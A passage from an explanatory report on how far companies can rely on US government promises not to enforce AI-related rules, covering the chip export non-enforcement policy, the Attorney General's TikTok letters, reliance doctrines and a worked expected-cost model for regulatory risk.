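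Commerce also has arguments. The 2023 duty, as BIS restated it in May 2026, applies to chips exported "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered company. If a data centre in Malaysia ordered a thousand chips because a Chinese customer had already agreed to rent them all, BIS could say that the chips were "for" that customer from the day they left the factory. The 2009 and 2014 opinions do not resolve this, because they concerned the service of providing computing power and predate the 2023 duty. BIS had also given some warning. On the day of the May 2025 press release, it issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, which Reed Smith summarised as a reminder that older catch-all controls could apply when a supplier knew how a customer would use the chips.

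An operator's legal risk probably depends on how it bought the chips. If it built a general-purpose data centre and later rented part of it to a Chinese company, it can rely on the older opinions with some confidence. Its case is weaker if it bought the hardware under a contract with such a customer, and its purchase orders and customer agreements are then likely to matter more than the press releases.

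## Checking whether a promise not to enforce protects those who rely on it

After Commerce promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a company that broke it was safe only if nobody with the power to bring a case did so. A lawyer assessing such a promise would check who else can enforce the law, and then how long they have to do so. Whether a court would accept reliance on the promise as a defence matters only if someone still has the power and the time to bring a case.

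### Who else can bring a case

A promise not to enforce covers, at most, the office that makes it. States can also enforce some federal statutes. For example, state attorneys general can sue under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which limits the data that websites and apps may collect from children under 13. A company whose chatbot collects such data could therefore still face state lawsuits if the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal enforcer, relaxes its enforcement.

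Private plaintiffs may also be able to sue. For decades the Department of Labor took no action against drug companies that classed their sales representatives as "outside salesmen", a category with no right to overtime pay. Two representatives sued their employer, and the department took their side. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to defer to the department's new position, because its long inaction had given the industry no warning. The company won, but *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (2017), by the constitutional law professor Zachary Price, points out that it could have lost if the Court's own reading of the law had favoured the employees.

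Under other statutes, a single federal office decides whether to enforce. GAO describes Commerce as exclusively responsible for enforcing export controls, although Justice Department prosecutors, who do not take instructions from Commerce, bring any criminal charges. Even where one office has sole power, its next head could decide to enforce, and the current head may change their mind or pursue only companies that have fallen out of favour.

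### How long the government has

For most federal civil penalties, the government must start its case within five years of the date when the claim "first accrued", under section 2462 of title 28 of the US Code (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Time for commencing proceedings*, 2021). The Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that the five years run from the violation, not from the day the government discovers it, even in a fraud case. Business Law Today describes that ruling and another in 2017 as unanimous defeats for government efforts to get around the limit.

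Five years is longer than a presidential term, so the government can still bring a case over any violation from one term during at least the first year of the next. If the violation occurred in a term's final year, the government has the whole of the next term to bring a case. The Export Control Reform Act also has a five-year limit, as Pillsbury warned exporters, so the government could bring a case in June 2030 over a chip sale made in June 2025.

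The deadline is not certain protection, because Congress can extend a limitation period that is still running. In April 2024, it doubled the limit for sanctions violations to ten years, and the longer limit covered every violation whose five years had not yet run out. Section 2462 also protects only offenders who could be found in the United States during the five years, so it may not protect foreign companies with no American office.

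Repealing a law does not normally excuse earlier breaches either. Under a general federal statute, penalties already incurred survive a repeal unless Congress expressly cancels them. The Supreme Court took a similar view of regulations in *United States v. Hark* (1944), allowing prosecution for breaches of a wartime price rule that the government had since revoked. Formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 therefore ended most of the duties under it, but probably not liability for earlier breaches.

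### What courts do with official assurances

Prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use in lethal injections of certain drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It left open whether the presumption holds when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its statutory responsibilities.

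*Chaney* makes non-enforcement policies easy to adopt and hard to challenge. It protects an agency against people who want more enforcement, but it does not protect a company that the agency later decides to pursue. The agency's discretion to leave a violation alone also lets it act on that violation while the limitation period lasts.

Under a rule called estoppel, a private person often cannot go back on a statement that someone else has reasonably relied on. Federal courts almost never apply this rule to the government. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the Supreme Court let the government take back Medicare payments that a health-care provider had claimed on wrong advice from the insurer that handled claims for the government. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy worker had asked a Navy office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office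 gave him an outdated figure, and he lost six months of benefits. The Court held that an official's mistake cannot authorise a payment that Congress has not authorised. The Court has never ruled out estoppel against the government altogether, but a federal appeals court that Price cites noted in 2013 that the Supreme Court had reversed every ruling it had reviewed that applied estoppel against the government.

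Defendants have done better when officials misled them about what the law allowed. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating communism let witnesses refuse to answer questions based on a right not to incriminate themselves. An Ohio immunity law had taken that right away, and the state convicted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions as a kind of entrapment. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), it did the same for protesters whom the police had told they could demonstrate across the street from a courthouse.

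The case closest to business regulation is *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973). The government prosecuted a company under an 1899 statute for discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the statute, had long read it as covering only waste that obstructed shipping. The Court held that the company should have had the chance to prove it relied on that reading, even though the reading was probably wrong.

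Lower courts have kept this defence narrow. The defendant usually has to show that an official responsible for the law actively misled them about what it permitted. The reliance must also have been reasonable, meaning that a person who sincerely wanted to obey the law would have believed the official and asked nothing further. Courts have rejected the defence where officials gave mixed messages and where state officials gave advice about federal law. They have also rejected it where the assurance went to somebody else, so a company gets no defence from a regulator's letter to its competitor.

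Federal marijuana cases show how harsh the limits of such a promise can be. From 2009 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to concentrate on people who complied with state medical marijuana laws, and growers and shops opened across several states. In a Montana case, a federal judge accepted that officials' words were enough to convince people they could enter the business without fear of federal prosecution. He still rejected the general defence based on those words, because no federal official had ever stated that growing or selling marijuana was legal. Some defendants faced minimum sentences of five years. The judge let defendants argue to the jury that a particular official had given them more specific assurances.

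Price attributes the pattern to the separation of powers. English kings once claimed a power to suspend laws, and the US Constitution denies it to presidents by requiring them to execute the laws faithfully. If courts protected everyone who relied on a promise of non-enforcement, a president could cancel a statute by inviting people to break it. Courts therefore distinguish an official's reading of an unclear law, which Congress may have left to the official, from a promise to ignore a clear one. Commerce's May 2025 chip announcement was a promise to ignore a clear rule.

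The fair notice doctrine follows the same distinction. Federal law bans "indecent" broadcasts, and for years the Federal Communications Commission tolerated a single swear word or a brief moment of nudity. It tightened the policy in 2004 and applied the new version to programmes that Fox and ABC had already aired. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012) the Supreme Court set aside the commission's findings against the broadcasters because it hadn't given them fair warning. The commission's past practice could help define "indecent" because the word is vague, so a company that breaks a precisely worded rule can't make the same argument.

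| Doctrine | Leading cases | Does it protect a firm from civil penalties? | Does it protect a firm from criminal charges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion not to enforce | *Heckler v. Chaney* | No | No |
| Estoppel against the government | *Community Health Services*; *OPM v. Richmond* | Almost never | Almost never |
| Officials misled the defendant about the law | *Raley*; *Cox*; *Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical* | Not so far | Yes, if the reliance was reasonable |
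| Fair notice | *FCC v. Fox* | Yes, where the law was unclear | Yes, where the law was unclear |

The gap in the third row matters most for technology companies, because the penalties they face are usually civil. Price argues that the defence should extend to civil penalties when an agency has specifically assured a particular party that the party's plans are lawful, because the constitutional guarantee of due process covers civil as well as criminal penalties. He would allow the defence much more readily for ordinary citizens who phone a tax helpline than for a company with good lawyers.

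### The TikTok letters

The best-documented technology case is TikTok. Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. From 19 January 2025 the Act barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Companies that violate the Act face a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result, according to the codified text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

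TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty for a company that kept the whole service running was 170 million × $5,000, or $850 billion. An app store's maximum penalty grew more slowly, because most users already had the app and only new downloads and updates counted. A million of those would still have brought it to $5 billion.

The Supreme Court upheld the Act unanimously on 17 January 2025. Alan Rozenshtein (2025) recounts in *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* that Apple and Google then removed TikTok from their app stores, and the infrastructure companies Oracle and Akamai cut off their services. Within hours Trump, who was not yet president, urged the companies to restore TikTok and promised an executive order to protect them. Oracle and Akamai relied on that promise and restored their services, although they had far more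 to lose than Apple and Google, which waited.

On 20 January the new president ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days, and told the Attorney General to send each company a letter saying it had not broken the law. He could instead have tried to use the Act's 90-day extension, but that required him to certify to Congress that a legally binding sale was under way, and none was. Rozenshtein thought even a false certification would probably have protected the companies better than the order did, because it would have used a power that Congress had granted.

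The letters were not public at the time. Anthony Tan (2025) noted in a Freedom of Information Act request, *AG/DOJ Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166 Application of PAFACA Act to TikTok*, that the Justice Department had answered an earlier request with "no records". The department released the letters that summer, and Lawfare lists ten companies that received them.

The Department of Justice's released collection, *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), shows how the assurances grew stronger. On 30 January the Acting Attorney General, James McHenry, told Apple, Google, Microsoft and Fastly that the department would take no action against them, that they had committed no violation, and that they could continue to serve TikTok. Apple wrote back on 8 February and Google on 10 February. On 11 February the new Attorney General,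 Pam Bondi, told both companies that the department was also "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period from 19 January to 5 April. Two days later TikTok was back in both app stores. AppleInsider's *DOJ lack of TikTok ban enforcement* attributes Apple's decision to the Attorney General's assurance rather than to a belief that the service was legal.

In April the president extended the suspension to 19 June, and Bondi sent a new round of letters. All ten companies received a finding that they had committed no violation. They did not all receive the promise to give up claims:

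| Company | Claims given up, 19 January to 5 April | Claims given up, 5 April to 19 June |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Google | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft, T-Mobile | Yes | No |
| Digital Realty | Unclear: the letter names Amazon | No |
| Akamai, Fastly, LG, Oracle | No | No |

In its letter to Digital Realty, a data-centre company, the department gave up its claims against "Amazon", presumably because somebody copied the text from Amazon's letter of the same date. A court would probably treat the name as a mistake, but a company facing a penalty in the billions would not want to depend on that. Microsoft's letter of 5 April left out the promise not to enforce. Three days later Bondi sent Microsoft another letter, giving up claims for the period to 5 April but not for the extension. Of the released letters, the weakest went to Oracle and Akamai, which had taken the greatest risk.

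The president extended the suspension several more times. In September 2025 he approved a sale, and in January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20%. The department had brought no case against any of the companies. Under the Act, a qualifying sale ends the prohibition but does not cancel penalties for the preceding year. The five-year limit on those penalties runs out between January 2030 and January 2031, one to two years after the next president takes office.

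### Whether the letters would hold up

No court has ruled on the letters. A company defending itself with one would start with the Attorney General's control of government litigation. Attorneys general routinely settle cases, and their settlements bind later administrations. Bondi cited this power in the letters. She also noted that only the Attorney General can investigate and enforce under the Act, so no other office could object that she had given away its claims.

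The company could add that Bondi told it that its conduct was lawful, as well as promising not to sue. The Supreme Court protected reliance on statements about the law in *Raley* and *Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical*. Each letter went to a named company about a particular service, and some answered the company's own questions. These features fit the kind of case in which Price would extend the defence to civil penalties. The company could also argue that companies would have less reason to ask regulators for guidance or to settle if a new administration could ignore its predecessor's written undertakings.

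The case against the letters is stronger. Bondi told companies that they could go on doing what the Act forbids, on the theory that the Act must not intrude on the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs. Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* describes the letters as an exercise of the old royal power to dispense with the law, and objects that the same theory would let a president ignore hundreds of other statutes that touch on foreign relations. In KWBU's *Constitutional law professor discusses exemption of tech companies from TikTok ban* (2025), a broadcast interview, Price was asked whether the administration could simply not enforce the Act and replied, "I don't think so."

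The finding that the companies did not violate the Act is especially hard to defend. The Act plainly covers app stores and hosting services, and Rozenshtein notes that identical conduct cannot be lawful for 75 days and unlawful on the 76th. He also doubts that any of these companies could show reasonable reliance. The companies cut TikTok off when the Act took effect, which suggests they understood it, and the January order included the usual disclaimer that it created no enforceable rights.

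The comparison with settlements also has limits. Courts hold the government to plea bargains and immunity agreements, but in those the defendant gives something up, such as the right to a trial. The TikTok companies gave up nothing, there was no lawsuit to settle, and much of the conduct had not yet happened.

In Price's account, officials may let completed violations go but may not excuse future ones, which suggests that letters covering past conduct are the strongest. Bondi's letters to Amazon and T-Mobile on 10 March covered seven weeks that had already passed and less than four still to come, so a court could uphold them in part. Her February letter to Apple covered 53 days still to come. Apple had kept TikTok out of its store until then, so the letter had little past conduct to forgive and almost entirely gave permission for future conduct. A letter that gave up claims only for a period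 that had already ended would be much harder to attack, and a company in this position could ask for one after each period.

Even a void letter may help reduce a company's penalty, because the $5,000 per user is a maximum and judges generally take good faith into account when setting civil penalties. The companies may also never need a legal defence. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* suggests they are betting that any future administration will have higher priorities than fighting large technology companies over a popular app.

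Some scholars would protect reliance more broadly. Mary Fan, in *Legalization Conflicts and Reliance Defenses*, argues that people should have a defence when the officials in charge of a criminal law openly accept another government's decision to legalise the same conduct, as federal officials did with state marijuana laws. Price replies that this rule would have had ugly results. Federal officials left civil rights laws unenforced in the segregated South for decades, and under Fan's principle state officials could have used that neglect as a defence. He also rejects a compromise under which a new administration could enforce a law only against later conduct, because each president could then suspend any law for four years. He calls his own defence of the existing rules "uneasy" because he thinks they treat marijuana sellers and immigrants unfairly.

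### Protections from strongest to weakest

Some assurances fall between a change in the law and a promise not to enforce it. Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a law while leaving the law in place, as it has done with medical marijuana and with energy standards for certain light bulbs. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the marijuana provision stops prosecutions of people who comply with state law. The ban lasts only as long as Congress renews it, and it is unsettled whether prosecutors could later bring charges over conduct from the years it covered. Price thinks courts should be generous to people who relied on such a ban, because Congress itself made the choice and no president has usurped its power.

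Officials who invite companies to report their own violations in return for leniency also have less freedom to break their promise. The Federal Aviation Administration had a policy of not punishing airlines for certain safety violations if they reported them and agreed to a full remedy. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that the agency could not depart from that policy in a particular airline's case. Price would go further and bar the government from using information that people supplied in reliance on its promise not to use it against them. A company that reports its violations in return for leniency is therefore better protected than one that keeps breaking the law because officials said they would not enforce it.

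The list below ranks protections by how well they would stand up in court if a later administration brought a case. Companies can sometimes get stronger protection by asking for it, as Apple and Google did in February 2025.

| Protection, strongest first | What it gives the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that removes the duty and expressly cancels past penalties | Complete protection | Congress rarely acts quickly |
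| A published amendment or formal stay (a temporary suspension) of a regulation, or an extension that the statute itself allows | Conduct during that time is lawful | A court may strike it down; it does not usually excuse earlier breaches |
| A licence, or a court-approved settlement that names the company | Protection for the conduct it describes | It covers nothing else, and false information can void it |
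| A ban by Congress on spending money to enforce the law | No federal case while the ban lasts | The conduct stays unlawful, and private parties may still sue |
| An official written opinion that the conduct is lawful, on a point where the law is unclear | A good defence to criminal charges and often to civil penalties | The agency can change its view for the future |
| A letter to a named company giving up past claims | A plausible but untested defence | A court may find that the official had no power to write it |
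| A letter to a named company giving up future claims, or promising not to act | Strong practical comfort while the same officials stay in office | Courts have generally refused to enforce such promises |
| A general non-enforcement policy in an executive order or memorandum | Practical comfort only | Any successor can revoke it, and past breaches stay open for years |
| A press release, speech or social media post | At most, evidence of good faith when a judge sets the penalty | It may not even describe the policy correctly |

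## Judging how likely a government promise is to last

Weak legal protection hurts a company only if the government goes back on its word. Exporters who ignored the AI Diffusion Rule for eighteen months had little more than a press release behind them, and Commerce never brought a case under the rule. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a promise therefore has to estimate how long it will last, as well as how it would fare in court. Five questions help:

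- What would it cost the people who made the promise to break it?
- Who else would have to agree before they could?
- When does the office next change hands?
- Does the speaker have the power to do what he or she has promised?
- What did the same office do with its last promise of this kind?

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from government debt, telephone companies and central banks, where researchers can count loans and phone lines and track interest rates. AI policy is too new to have a comparable record, and some of these findings apply to it better than others.

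### The cost of breaking a promise, and who could prevent it

England's public debt is the classic case. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the loan came due, he paid the interest, kept the principal and made the lenders renew. The Crown later cut the rate to 8% on its own authority and repaid nothing until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) lists four such forced loans between 1604 and 1625, and the Crown broke the terms of all four.

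A king who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay. North and Weingast argue that this reason fails when lenders most need it, because a king fighting a war for his survival cares little about the interest he will pay in ten years. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William III, lenders no longer had to rely on that reason alone. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest, and judges became independent. In 1694 a group of lenders incorporated as the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts and would have had to stop payments if the government defaulted.

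Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% at the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. A borrower who wants far more money would normally have to pay a higher rate, so the falling rate suggests that lenders saw much less risk.

This is a before-and-after comparison of one country, though, and it looks weaker when other countries are considered. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688 and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) defends 1688 as a turning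 point but credits a different set of constitutional reforms.

The most useful criticism for readers of AI policy is that the number of veto players matters less than who they are. *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) points out that landowners dominated the English Parliament after 1688 and could have gained from a default, because land taxes serviced the debt. The lenders were safe because they belonged to the Whig party, whose landowning members voted with them on finance in return for support on religion and foreign policy. In France in 1715, one proposal to limit the king's power was meant to make repudiating the debt easier.

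Lenders can charge more when they doubt a government, but a company relying on leniency in AI policy has no such compensation. The point about vetoes still applies. Someone assessing a promise about AI can list each person or body that could stop its withdrawal and ask whether they want the promise kept. Usually nobody can stop the withdrawal of a non-enforcement policy, so it lasts only as long as breaking it would hurt the officials who made it.

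A government can also let a promise lapse even when nobody is blocking it. The 2024 election manifesto of Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won a large majority, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that it did not fully commit to an AI bill in its first parliamentary session. Delay probably did the party little political harm, because few voters had chosen Labour for its AI policy.

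### When the office changes hands

In 1710 Queen Anne replaced her Whig ministers with Tories, and in October the Tories won a landslide in the House of Commons. According to *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage, 2007), Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and early November. The next year the new government, which was struggling to service its short-term navy debts, forced the creditors to exchange them for shares in the South Sea Company. The constitution was the same as under the Whigs. Stasavage concludes that Britain's credibility as a borrower was secure only from 1715, when a long period of Whig rule began.

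Courts can sometimes keep a government promise in force after the officials who made it have left. Investment in British telecoms jumped in the decade before 1994, although Britain has no constitutional protection against ministers or regulators changing their minds. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, attribute the increase to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts. They add the condition that changes in government are not long-term.

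In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, while President Trump stays in office until 20 January 2029. The effect on a promise depends on who can withdraw it. Congress cannot withdraw a non-enforcement policy or a letter from the Attorney General, so those are about as likely to last as before. New committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena records, which may make officials more careful about what they put in writing.

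When the president's party loses both chambers of Congress, promises of new legislation become much weaker because the president needs the other party's votes to pass it. Existing statutes become safer because repealing one normally needs the consent of both parties. Stasavage found something similar in 1701–08, when the government still borrowed cheaply although the Whigs held only the House of Lords. Protections that Congress has to renew every year, such as a ban on spending money to enforce a law, depend on the new majority, and presidents find it hard to veto the spending bills that contain them.

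Under the Congressional Review Act, the new Congress can also use a fast-track resolution to try to overturn a rule that an agency submitted in roughly the last 60 working days of the previous session. The chip rule of 19 November 2026 should qualify, provided that BIS has sent it to Congress. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress is fairly unlikely to overturn the rule for as long as he wants it.

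For most AI promises that rest on executive discretion, the date to plan around is January 2029. That is a little over two years away, well within the five-year limitation period for anything a company does now.

### Whether the speaker has the power

A president who promises that Congress will pass a law is making a forecast. Speakers without formal power may still influence those who have it, and one study measured this influence.

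Starting in April 2018, President Trump repeatedly tweeted demands for lower interest rates from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which sets rates without needing his approval. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019) matched these tweets, timed to the second, with trades in federal funds futures. The price of these contracts depends on the average interest rate in a later month, so a change in price shows a shift in traders' expectations. The researchers compared the last trade before each tweet with the first trade at least five minutes after it, and excluded tweets that coincided with other relevant news.

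On average the expected rate fell by 0.26 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, per tweet. The Federal Reserve usually moves rates by 25 basis points, so this is equivalent to a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of a cut. The fall was larger for contracts further in the future, reaching 0.64 basis points for those more than a year ahead. Contracts that expired before the next rate-setting meeting, which served as a control group, barely moved. Over a full day the average fall was 2.15 basis points, equivalent to a rise of 8.6 percentage points in the chance of a cut, although a longer window includes more unrelated news. The researchers also estimated that actual monetary policy loosened after the tweets. If so, traders were right to take them seriously.

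So statements by a powerful person can be informative even when that person cannot carry them out. But each one moved the odds only a little, and the study measured what traders believed about future policy, not how long promises last. There is also no futures contract on AI enforcement, though share prices are a rough substitute and the arithmetic is the same. Suppose an export ban would cut a chipmaker's value by 20%, and its shares fall 1% within minutes of a post threatening the ban. That means investors have raised the chance of a ban by about five percentage points. The estimate is unreliable if other news arrived at the same time or if investors misjudge what the ban would cost.

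On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held 6–3, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected those members (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will, but the Federal Reserve keeps its independence.

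A president's post about what the Federal Trade Commission will do to an AI company is much closer to an instruction than it was in 2024. A promise from the commission alone is less likely to last, because the president can replace the commissioners who made it.

### What the office did last time

A government's record helps in judging a new promise only if the earlier promise faced similar pressure. James I paid the interest on his loan for the first year, and a lender who judged him by that would have been badly misled. An AI regulator that has kept a popular promise for a year has not yet shown how it would behave after a serious accident or a change of minister. The best comparison is a promise the same office made earlier and later found inconvenient.

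Here are the questions applied to four promises:

| Promise | Who must agree to withdraw it? | Next date to watch | Within the speaker's power? | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's May 2025 policy not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Nobody outside the executive branch | Had no end date | Yes, though GAO found that Commerce should first have told Congress | BIS narrowed it after a year and rescinded most of the rule after eighteen months |
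| The Attorney General's TikTok letters | Nobody outside the executive branch | January 2029 | Doubtful | No cases against the companies |
| Commerce's suspension of its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Nobody, but Commerce must publish an amendment | 10 January 2027 | Yes | Commerce has extended it once |
| Labour's manifesto pledge on the most powerful AI models | Nobody; the bill still needs Parliament's votes | The next general election | Yes, with its majority | No full commitment to a bill in the first session |

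The narrowing of the chip policy suggests that a company relying on a promise from Commerce may face a bigger risk from later reinterpretation than from outright reversal.

### What telephone investors needed

The research closest to an AI company's position concerns private investment under a regulator's control. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many regulatory procedures could work as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, long-term investment did not take place.

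Jamaica limited its power to break a promise to investors by putting the promise in a contract. According to Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, whichever party won an election there controlled Parliament and could rewrite any statute, so a statute offered investors little protection. In 1988 the government instead gave the telephone company 25-year licences, which counted as contracts. They guaranteed a return of 17.5% to 20% on shareholders' equity, sent price disputes to arbitration, and let the company go to court, with a final appeal to the Privy Council in London. Between 1987 and 1991, the number of main lines rose by 38% and the company's inflation-adjusted fixed assets by 87%.

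Argentina sold its telephone network in a hurry, before it had a working regulator. The buyers took over in November 1990 with licences that let them raise prices in line with inflation. From 1 April 1991, a law to stabilise the currency banned all such indexation. Ministers then demanded a price cut, and the companies gave way. They still made large profits, because the government had let prices rise steeply before the sale. Spiller thinks the government had to set prices that high because investors had so few safeguards, so its poor credibility meant higher bills for customers.

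Spiller explains that telephone companies need more reassurance than a spice factory does because their cables are useless for anything else, so the owner cannot leave when the terms get worse, and because their customers are voters who like low prices. In AI, this best describes data centres, whose buildings and grid connections cannot move, though their chips can. A software company that can withdraw a product from a country within a day has much less at stake and can rely on a weaker promise.

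These are case studies of a handful of countries whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Wallsten, who assembled data on 30 countries in Africa and Latin America for 1984–97, noted that earlier work on telecoms reform was mostly case studies of this kind. A later statistical study, Trillas and Montoya's *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, supports part of the argument. It measured the independence of telecoms regulators in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries, both on paper and in practice. More people had telephones where regulators had both kinds of independence, but independence on paper alone was a partly misleading guide.

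### How a government can bind itself

Governments have several ways to make a promise harder to break, and each one costs them some freedom to change course.

The simplest kind of promise is a formal stay with an end date, like Commerce's suspension of the affiliates rule. A stay binds Commerce less than it would bind most agencies, because Commerce can amend export controls without taking comments first. The government gives up little because it can let the stay expire, which leaves companies uncertain as the end date approaches.

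A legislature can go further and write a safe harbour, a provision that protects anyone who meets certain conditions. The Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 protects American employers who in good faith follow the Labor Department's written interpretations of wage law, or its enforcement policy, even if the department later changes its position. If Congress had put a similar clause in the export-control statute, exporters could have relied on the May 2025 press release with far more confidence. When the department gets the law wrong, however, this protection costs workers wages that the law gave them. Officials may also give less advice if they know it will be binding. A safe harbour for AI developers that named a particular test or an amount of computing power could be out of date within a year, and changing it would take a new statute.

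A government that signs a contract can still change the law, but it has to pay if the change breaks the contract. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, the buyers could record the losses they took on as an asset, called "supervisory goodwill", and count it towards the capital they had to hold. Congress ended the practice in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three banks that later sued. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. The third bank, Glendale Federal, eventually recovered about $381 million, about fifteen years after Congress changed the law.

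In *Winstar*, the banks had made agreements with authorised officials and given something valuable in exchange, so the case does not help a company that has no agreement and invests because of an announcement. The companies that received TikTok letters gave nothing in return for them. A government that expects to rewrite its AI rules every year would be unwise to sign many contracts like the banks', because each revision could bring a claim for damages.

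Delegation hands the decision to a body that politicians do not control. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, traces how independent regulators spread across Europe from the 1980s. Governments set them up partly to reassure investors in privatised utilities and partly to protect their policies from the next government. Stasavage's condition applies here too, so delegation protects people only if someone on their side can veto a law that revokes it. But after *Slaughter*, an American president needs no new law to take control of most agencies. Delegation can also do harm when it works. Spiller warns that an independent agency with a vague mandate could bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes.

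### Whether fast-moving technology changes the answer

Every system of utility regulation has to trade off stable rules against the ability to respond to events, according to *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, a World Bank comparison of five countries. Jamaica's licences attracted investment by fixing the rules for a generation. When mobile phones arrived, the telephone company argued that its monopoly covered them. Spiller reports that the government took the company's side and prepared a bill to extend the monopoly to wireless services. The two agreed to dismantle the monopoly only in 1999, though that was still fourteen years before the licences were due to expire.

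AI changes faster than telephones did, which is an argument for binding governments less. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study on the future of European AI governance, in which researchers questioned a panel of experts over several rounds. Most of the panel expected AI to outpace governments over the next decade, and one member suggested agile rule-making and supervised test environments. Another replied that the complaint about slow regulators is old and not always true. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) uses the EU's AI Act to argue that a reasonable amount of legal uncertainty is necessary, because regulators and companies learn what abstract requirements mean by working them out in practice.

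The argument is sound for future rules. Nobody in 2026 knows what a sensible safety test will look like in 2030, and a government that promised to keep today's test would regret it. But regulators learn nothing by punishing companies for following last year's official position. A government can promise to apply changes only to later conduct, and to give a minimum period of notice, while keeping full control over the content of the rules. BIS partly did this when it gave data-centre operators 90 days in November 2026. Companies that lobby for certainty would do better to ask for these promises than for a freeze on the rules.

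### Putting numbers on the risk

A company can turn its answers into a rough expected cost with three guesses: the chance each year that the government withdraws the promise, the share of withdrawals that reach back to punish past conduct, and the likely penalty. If the yearly chance is q, the chance of withdrawal within n years is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The following figures are hypothetical. If the promise has a 15% chance of being withdrawn each year, it has a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of lasting five years and a 56% chance of being withdrawn in that time. If one withdrawal in three applies to past conduct, the risk of a penalty is about 19%. If the penalty would be $200 million, the expected cost is about $37 million, which the company can compare with the cost of complying now.

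Five years is the right period for most federal civil penalties because it matches the limitation period.

The table changes one guess at a time:

| Guess | Withdrawal within five years | Risk of a penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 56% | 19% | $37 million |
| Yearly chance of 5% | 23% | 8% | $15 million |
| Yearly chance of 30% | 83% | 28% | $55 million |
| One withdrawal in ten reaches back | 56% | 6% | $11 million |
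| Two withdrawals in three reach back | 56% | 37% | $74 million |
| Penalty of $50 million | 56% | 19% | $9 million |
| Penalty of $1 billion | 56% | 19% | $185 million |

Doubling the yearly chance of withdrawal from 15% to 30% raises the expected cost by only half, whereas doubling the penalty or the share of withdrawals that apply to past conduct doubles it. Even if withdrawal were certain, the expected cost would be $67 million. Legal work on whether a change could apply to past conduct will often improve the estimate more than arguing about whether officials will change their minds, as companies tend to do.

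The company can also work backwards from the cost of complying. If compliance costs $20 million, complying is cheaper under the starting guesses, and relying on the promise becomes cheaper only if the yearly chance of withdrawal is below about 7%, or if fewer than 18% of withdrawals apply retroactively. If compliance costs $60 million, relying on the promise is cheaper unless the yearly chance of withdrawal is above about 37%. A company that is unsure of its exact guesses may still be quite sure whether they fall above or below these thresholds.

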